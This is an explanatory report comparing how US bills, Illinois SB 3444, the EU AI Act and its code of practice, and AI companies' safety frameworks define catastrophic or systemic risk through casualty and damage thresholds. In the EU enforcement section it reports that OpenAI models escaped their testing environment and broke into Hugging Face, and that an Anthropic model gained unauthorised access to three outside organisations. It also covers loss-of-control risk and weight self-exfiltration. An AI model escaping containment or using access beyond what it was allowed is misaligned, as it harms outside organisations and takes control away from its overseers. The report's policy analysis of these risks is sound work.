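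The benefits test affects whether the Secretary hears about the danger, though it plays no part in the Secretary's decision to issue an emergency order. An evaluator must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it fails the benefits test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator who thought the model in the example was worth its risk would have no duty to refer it, even if the risk was imminent. The bill gives smaller developers no such evaluator, and no one has a duty to refer their models.

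### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In a statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic described the draft as a version of its Advanced AI Framework, the policy proposals it had been promoting since June.

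The definition uses California's figures but, on the reported wording, is narrower than the one in SB 53. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder and the other crimes. The blocking power would therefore not cover a model that coached someone through making nerve gas, however many people the gas could kill. The definition also replaces SB 53's "material" risk with "imminent" risk, so the test is how soon the risk will arrive rather than how serious it is. A biological attack can take months to prepare, so a model's help in the first month might create a very serious risk long before anyone would call the attack imminent.

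The two federal proposals differ most in their procedure.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions |
| When the model goes off | When the order reaches the developer | When the court rules |
| How a judge treats the government's view | Asks whether it was arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" |
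| What the decision-maker must consider | Whether an imminent catastrophic risk exists | The risk, and the harm that blocking would do |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |

If an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a released model is helping people make a pathogen, the Commerce Department should know by Thursday under either proposal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have the model taken offline that afternoon and argue the case afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would petition a court, and people could keep using the model until a judge ruled.

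Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from anything the evaluator had found. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. It would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

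Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that developers choose and pay their own evaluators. The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but the evaluator will still want next year's contract. Bullock expects that unlicensed firms with no standards to meet will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm of not blocking the model. The complaint is fair, although the judge would certainly hear about the danger, since Commerce has to prove it. The imbalance would matter in a close case, because even if the judge accepted that the danger was real, the listed considerations would all favour leaving the model on.

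Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He compared this arrangement to how urgent workplace and chemical hazards reach a court today. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

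Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, rejects the comparison with workplace hazards. He argues that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He notes that even for workplaces, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first telling the employer. He wants the model taken down before the dispute is argued.

The possible harms favour acting first, because a wrongful delay could lead to deaths, while a wrongful suspension deprives a company of revenue and its customers of a tool for some weeks. But Anthropic's worry about abuse is also reasonable, because an official who can switch off a company's main product for 45 days without going to a judge can threaten to do so in unrelated disputes, even if no order ever follows. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously. A suspension that took effect at once but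 went before a judge within a few days would address most of both concerns, but neither bill provides for one as drafted.

The two men also disagreed about the figures. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it didn't excuse companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold has a different purpose in each text. California uses it to determine which dangers a developer must plan for, so setting it too high means the plan covers fewer dangers. Anthropic's draft uses it to determine when a court may stop a model, so setting it too high leaves a model that threatens 40 people on the market unless another law applies. Cimino added that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds, which Mowshowitz thinks have always been too high. Mowshowitz argues that lower ones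 used to be hard to win because opponents could raise nightmare scenarios about what they might cover, and that incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, have since provided real examples.

The revision Anthropic promised most firmly was to the bill's wording on state law, which Cimino conceded was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new version is meant to make clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its own models. Cimino offered only further discussion of the court's test and the thresholds.

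### The hundredth death in Illinois

SB 3444 uses similar figures to protect developers from lawsuits, whereas passing the threshold in the FRONTIER Act exposes them to a government order. A developer that had published the required safety documents and followed its protocol would be liable for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

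The bill's effect depends largely on the difference between negligence and recklessness. A developer is negligent if it fails to take precautions a reasonable company would have taken. It is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Most accident claims rest on negligence, because it is much easier to show that a company should have known about a risk than that it did know. The bill would remove negligence claims for the largest accidents but keep them for smaller ones.

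Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a test, didn't realise what the test would have shown, and had all its documents in order. If its model then contributes to a disaster of the kind the bill covers, and the average award per death is $5 million, the developer would owe the following damages.

| Deaths | Damages owed |
|---|---|
| 10 | $50 million |
| 50 | $250 million |
| 99 | $495 million |
| 100 | Nothing |
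| 1,000 | Nothing |

The developer owes $495 million for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. The hundredth death therefore takes away the first 99 families' claims, even though their losses haven't changed. Likewise, a careless developer owes $999 million for $999 million of property damage but nothing for $1 billion.

In these lawsuits, a developer could benefit from showing that it hurt more people, whereas defendants normally try to show that they hurt as few as possible. At around 95 casualties, the developer's lawyers would look for more victims, while the families' lawyers would argue that a survivor's injuries weren't serious or that the model had nothing to do with a particular death. Serious injuries count toward the 100-casualty threshold, and some take months to appear. A family that settled early might keep its money, while one that waited for a trial could lose its claim if a hospital's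 revised figures brought the total to 100.

A cap on damages would work differently, because the amount owed would never fall as the harm grew. If Illinois capped a careless developer's total liability at $500 million, the company would owe that much whether 100 or 1,000 people died. The cap would, however, leave many victims of a very large disaster undercompensated.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the bill focuses on serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses keep using the technology, and that it would help avoid a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Parts of the bill do fit the aim of avoiding conflicting rules. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), the bill's official page, a developer could satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable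 agreement with a federal agency. The act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so passing the FRONTIER Act might well end the shield.

Neither reason explains why the protection should begin at 100 casualties. Legislators could reward companies for publishing safety documents by reducing liability for accidents of every size, and could keep one disaster from bankrupting a useful company by capping its liability. Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that transparency rules should come with accountability, not an exemption from it. According to Cimino, Anthropic's own federal draft leaves state common law on liability in place.

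SB 3444 has stalled. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on February 4, 2026, and the Senate extended its committee deadline several times before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires audits and contains no such shield. SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

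The FRONTIER Act contains a smaller version of the same discontinuity, for evaluators. A licensed evaluator would be immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materialises. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. On the natural reading, someone hurt in an accident could sue an evaluator for a careless assessment if there were 50 casualties, but not if there were 51. The immunity has no exception for property damage above $1 billion. The sponsors may have feared, reasonably, that no firm would assess frontier models if a single mistake could ruin it, but a cap on liability or compulsory insurance could also address that fear.

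### Stopping a model without counting casualties

The federal government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market without defining catastrophe. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order on frontier models that the President issued that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

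Export controls let the government act quickly without anyone having to estimate deaths. For the same reason, a developer can't tell in advance which models are at risk or what it would have to fix. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first, but he still calls the June action terribly ad hoc and thinks it damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. Hashim thinks the episode motivated Anthropic's draft, which he reads as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. That would explain why the draft requires a judge.

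The FRONTIER Act is meant to close this route. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But the ban applies only where that risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for the decision. If Commerce gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country, the developer would have to prove the officials' real reason. Anthropic's draft is less clear. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino says that it doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the government could repeat what it did in June.

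Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a different reason for leaving out casualty figures. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. Because having a listed trait would be enough for a system to be banned, officials wouldn't need to show that a particular disaster was foreseeable, let alone imminent. This suits people who think the worst outcome is permanent loss of control, since a threshold of 50 deaths is of little use against a danger that may come without a smaller disaster as a warning.

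The hard part is choosing the traits. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize building today's AI. Supporters might accept that, but a ban on existing products is much harder to pass than a ban on future ones. The same month, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI (recursive self-improvement), as a priority for the next Congress. Hashim reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Developers already use AI in their research, so even the narrower ban would need a threshold for how much of the work a model may do before it counts as building its successor.

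## How does EU law define systemic risk without a death or damage figure?

The European Union's AI Act sets no casualty or damage figure for general-purpose models, whereas most American laws and bills on frontier models set both. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, the Act regulates these models by their capabilities. A company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Legislators left the company and its regulator to decide how much risk is too much.

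### What makes a risk systemic

Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, a systemic risk has to meet four conditions.

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
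4. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer to the businesses that build on its model and then to their customers.

The Act uses the word "significant", which it doesn't define, where the state laws use thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It does define "risk", as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. California's wording leaves open whether severity counts as well as probability.

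The harm doesn't have to come from a single incident, so small harms can add up. For example, a model that slightly worsened the mental health of 20 million users could pose a systemic risk.

The first condition is probably the narrowest. If a much weaker model could do the same damage, the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. A company could argue that biased hiring advice fails this condition because older and smaller models can also give it. The condition resembles the "marginal risk" test behind California's list of pathways. Its scope also changes as the technology advances, because a model that led the field in 2025 may be unremarkable by the end of 2026, even though it is just as dangerous.

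### The 10^25 presumption and how to contest it

*Article 51* of the Act places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

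A provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious evidence is test results showing that the model performs well below the leading models.

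The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement. A provider that argues its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category has the burden of proof. Good safeguards don't exempt a model, because the Commission sees them as helping to manage systemic risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission itself placed a model in the category on the basis of equivalent capabilities, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

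The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code think the presumption may soon cover too many models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the code, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold, measuring capability as well as computing power, or making it quicker to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

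### One death can be a serious incident

The Act defines a "serious incident" separately. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
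- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for a serious incident under EU law, even if it doesn't result from a systemic risk. A single death from a model's bad medical advice could therefore qualify, and the provider would have to report it if the model is in the systemic-risk category. California's pathways don't cover such a death.

In EU law, "systemic risk" determines which companies have the heaviest duties and which dangers they must plan for, while "serious incident" determines what they report. California's reporting categories are narrower, so European officials should hear about more of the small harms that could be early signs of larger ones.

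Regulators may also receive reports of many harms that do not reflect systemic risk. The word "indirectly" requires only a loose causal link, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will have been used at some point in the events leading up to many deaths. The Act has no equivalent of California's "materially contribute" requirement to exclude these cases.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

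Most of the detail needed to apply the broad definition is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act. Providers that don't sign must tell the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, how else they intend to comply.

The code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

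- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** helping to cause attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

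The first three categories overlap with California's pathways, but the cyber category also covers a model that helps human hackers. The state laws have no counterpart to manipulation, which could cause harm without killing anyone or damaging property, for instance by undermining an election.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and threats to public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. These risks must still meet the Act's conditions, and the specificity test excludes many of them. Speed and irreversibility count towards treating a risk as systemic, but neither is essential, so slow harms can also qualify.

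### Companies write their own tiers

For each of the four named risks, a provider must write a scale of measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider then describes which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and which safeguards it would need at each one.

Before releasing a model, the provider estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The code allows these estimates to be a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or words such as "moderate" or "critical". The provider compares the results with its own criteria and adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. If any risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced that risk and repeated the assessment. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on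 sale.

Two careful companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose one sets its highest acceptable tier at substantial help to a biology graduate, while the other rejects any model that gives substantial help to a beginner. A model that can coach a beginner through part of a dangerous procedure but offers little to graduates might pass at the first company and fail at the second. Both scales would be measurable and based on capabilities, as the code requires.

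CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This restrains providers only partly, because they can revise their frameworks between models. A provider that does so must record how and why and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days, so officials can see whether it relaxed a tier shortly before a model reached it.

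### Deadlines for different kinds of harm

The code sets a deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that only suspects a link must also report if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
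| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has two days to report a power cut and ten to report a death. One likely reason for the difference is that authorities can still limit the damage from an infrastructure failure, whereas working out whether a chatbot contributed to a death takes time.

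The cybersecurity row goes further than the Act. Signatories have five days to report a theft of model weights, even if it causes no further harm. Article 3 doesn't list a cybersecurity breach as a serious incident in its own right, so a company that hadn't signed the code could argue that it needn't report such a theft.

Near misses have no deadline of their own, but a company may have to reassess its framework or update its report on the model after one. After a serious incident, the company must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and keep the evidence for at least five years.

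### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

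In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

On August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those in the systemic-risk category, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and OpenAI about Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures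 insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

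*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible argument against coverage is that an unreleased model that escaped during a test might fit Article 3's exclusion for models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and the code covers development as well as release.

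The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, amended the Act but mostly changed rules other than those on systemic risk. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category for uses such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists those delays but no change to the systemic-risk rules, which the AI Office began enforcing on schedule. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls even the high-risk changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

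### Who benefits from open wording

The EU definition has no figure that a developer could stay just below to avoid it. A developer that foresees 40 deaths from its model falls short of California's casualty threshold, but in the EU it would still have to consider whether the risk was significant. One more death also wouldn't suddenly change a company's obligations, as it could under Illinois SB 3444. This flexibility is deliberate. The code calls on signatories to interpret its text according to its purpose, so that it stays relevant as AI develops.

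The lack of a figure makes it unclear what the law covers. The same drafters asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Without that statement, a cautious company may spend months documenting remote dangers while a bolder one ignores them, and neither can be sure it is right. New guidance has so far helped more with procedure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk, but not how large a risk has to be to count as systemic.

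Companies may still be tempted to game a threshold under open wording, because they write the threshold into their own documents. Setting a lenient risk tier there can have the same effect as forecasting few casualties in California. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

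Officials can check a casualty figure against a statute fairly easily, but to challenge a company's biology tiers, they need staff who understand the tests as well as the company does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The code's drafters had called for 100 in the office's safety unit.

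## How much harm do AI companies' safety policies set out to prevent?

AI companies began publishing safety policies in 2023, before any of these laws took effect. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies describe how the companies will test their models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they will add as those abilities grow. Few companies put a number on the harm they want to prevent. Of the seven below, only OpenAI and xAI clearly do, and OpenAI's figures are far higher.

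| Company | Policy and version | Term for the harm | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No general figure apparent |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Severe harm | None |
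| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, July 14, 2025 | Catastrophic outcome | None |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 20, 2025 | Catastrophic malicious use event | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Large-scale risk to public safety or national security | None |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Severe public safety risk | None |

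The dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Companies revise these policies often, so the last five may have newer versions.

xAI applies extra safeguards to requests that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of harm above its threshold, if the harm would come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Its dollar figure matches California's, and its casualty figure is twice as high. In practice the gap in casualties is wider, because xAI counts only deaths, while California also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 400 would pass California's casualty threshold but not xAI's.

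In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't appear to set a general figure.

A policy that sets no figure for harm can still be strict. If a company adds safeguards whenever a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, the safeguards apply whether the company expects 60 deaths or 60,000. But without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a policy covers a smaller disaster, such as one that kills 200 people.

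### From "many individuals" to "thousands"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". In April 2025 the company changed the defined term to "severe harm", replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people" and kept the dollar figure. It also dropped a remark that the definition included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, but the new definition still covers such threats because they could kill thousands of people.

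The newer wording is clearer but probably narrower. The older wording's "many" could have meant 100 people, but a risk now counts only if it could kill or gravely injure more than 100 people or cause enormous economic damage.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of specialists. Under the framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, and the company's leaders make the final decision, overseen by a board committee. If every kind of misuse went through that process, the same people would have less time to work on pandemic risks. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the footnote how it would handle a disaster that could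 kill 500 people, which is below the bar but far worse than ordinary misuse.

The size of the possible harm is one of five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which AI abilities to track most closely. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, "net new" (people couldn't already cause it in the same way with older tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Because of these criteria, OpenAI stopped closely tracking two kinds of harm in 2025. One was persuasion, which it had tracked in 2023 partly because a very persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. A definition based on deaths and financial losses is poorly suited to this sort of harm, because a manipulated election could do lasting damage that can't be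 measured as either.

The other was nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved to a list of subjects for further research. A nuclear weapon could easily exceed the casualty threshold, but OpenAI concluded that it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company may therefore leave even an enormous harm out of its closest tracking if it can't measure the AI ability that would lead to that harm.

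### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced that the company would change its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated to 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching the highest levels imagined in it.

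OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when it placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards from training to release. None of these announcements appears to change the definition of severe harm, so the April 2025 figures still seem to be in use.

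In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI had not promised to update it by then, and it did tighten its safeguards in the meantime, including by pausing some training for two weeks. Still, the policy is voluntary, so the company answers only to itself if it falls behind.

### A second document for regulators

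On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official safety plan under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the new framework applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, to specific legal duties.

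| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the worst risks | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Main term | Severe harm | Systemic risk |
| People | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | No | Yes, for the harm in the two rows above |
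| Manipulation of the public | Handled under other policies | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | On the research list | Included, but research continues |

OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean different things in two documents. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. The Frontier Governance Framework also describes systemic risks as risks of "severe harm", but it includes an incident with 51 deaths. An employee who reads that a model poses a risk of severe harm would need to know which document's meaning applies.

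OpenAI's newer document also leaves out the serious injuries that California counts. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's written one. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that its term covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, and a company can't narrow a statute by paraphrasing it. The figures are also only examples of what the definition includes, so it can also cover EU risks that have no figure.

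OpenAI's definition includes manipulation, but the company writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it, and it has set no risk tiers for manipulation. OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

In December 2025, Anthropic likewise published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, SB 53, and it continues to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The law requires a published plan but doesn't require a separate document, so other companies can use a single policy for both legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In its June 2026 proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a legal definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

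### What the gap between the figures means

OpenAI's thresholds are about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for monetary damage, if its wording is given the lowest natural reading of 2,000 people and $200 billion. If it means 5,000 people and $500 billion, the ratios are 100 and 500.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. But the state legislators chose much lower harm thresholds than OpenAI's.

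OpenAI uses its figure of 2,000 casualties to choose which abilities to track, and doesn't apply it to each possible attack, so its safeguards can also cover smaller disasters. A nerve gas attack that killed 300 people, for example, would be six times California's threshold but only 15% of OpenAI's. OpenAI tracks chemical and biological weapons together, and it requires strong safeguards once a model can give beginners meaningful help in making known threats of either kind. A model that could give beginners such help with nerve gas would therefore need those safeguards, even though the attack would be too small to count as severe harm.

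The two OpenAI documents also share much of their testing. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the upper tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the levels in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI adopted much lower harm figures for its legal duties without lowering the level of AI ability at which it acts. One explanation is that the same abilities could lead to either 51 deaths or 2,000, so one set of tests is enough. Another is that the company hasn't worked out which weaker abilities could cause the smaller disaster but not the larger one. It isn't clear from the documents which explanation is right.

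In some ways OpenAI's definition of severe harm is wider than California's, though its thresholds are higher. It counts all economic damage, including lost sales, which California's property threshold may not cover. A cyberattack that cost businesses $250 billion in lost sales but destroyed $500 million of property would meet OpenAI's threshold and might not meet California's. OpenAI also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, as California does. If criminals used a model for 300 attacks that each destroyed $900 million of property, the $270 billion total would meet OpenAI's threshold, but no single attack would reach California's $1 billion.

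OpenAI also has rules for smaller harms. Under the November policy, it investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses it where possible and appropriate, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. These rules would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which did far less harm than 50 deaths would.

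The gap matters most when a new kind of danger appears. Suppose OpenAI finds one risk with a 10% chance of killing 500 people, and another with a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000. The first has the higher expected death toll, 50 compared with five, but only the second is large enough to qualify for close tracking under the Preparedness Framework, provided it is plausible and meets the other criteria. Both would meet the lower thresholds in the Frontier Governance Framework if the deaths in each case came from a single incident.

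### Which promises a regulator can enforce

The Frontier Governance Framework is the OpenAI document that California can enforce. OpenAI has named it as its framework, and California penalizes large developers that break the frameworks they publish. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The European Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the code of practice, but it uses the commitments a company makes under the code to judge whether the company has complied with the Act.

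The Preparedness Framework doesn't have the same status, but OpenAI can't ignore it. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed it, California might treat the claim as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. A regulator could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the enforceable plan, but the wording is loose enough for OpenAI to dispute that.

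One of OpenAI's strictest commitments is in its Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce than its Frontier Governance Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The third tier of the Frontier Governance Framework describes almost the same cyber and biological abilities, but the document doesn't explicitly require a halt. It does forbid release while the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI considers acceptable. Several of its other commitments are weak. For example, the company "may" ask outside experts for advice, so a regulator would struggle to show that failing to ask was a violation.

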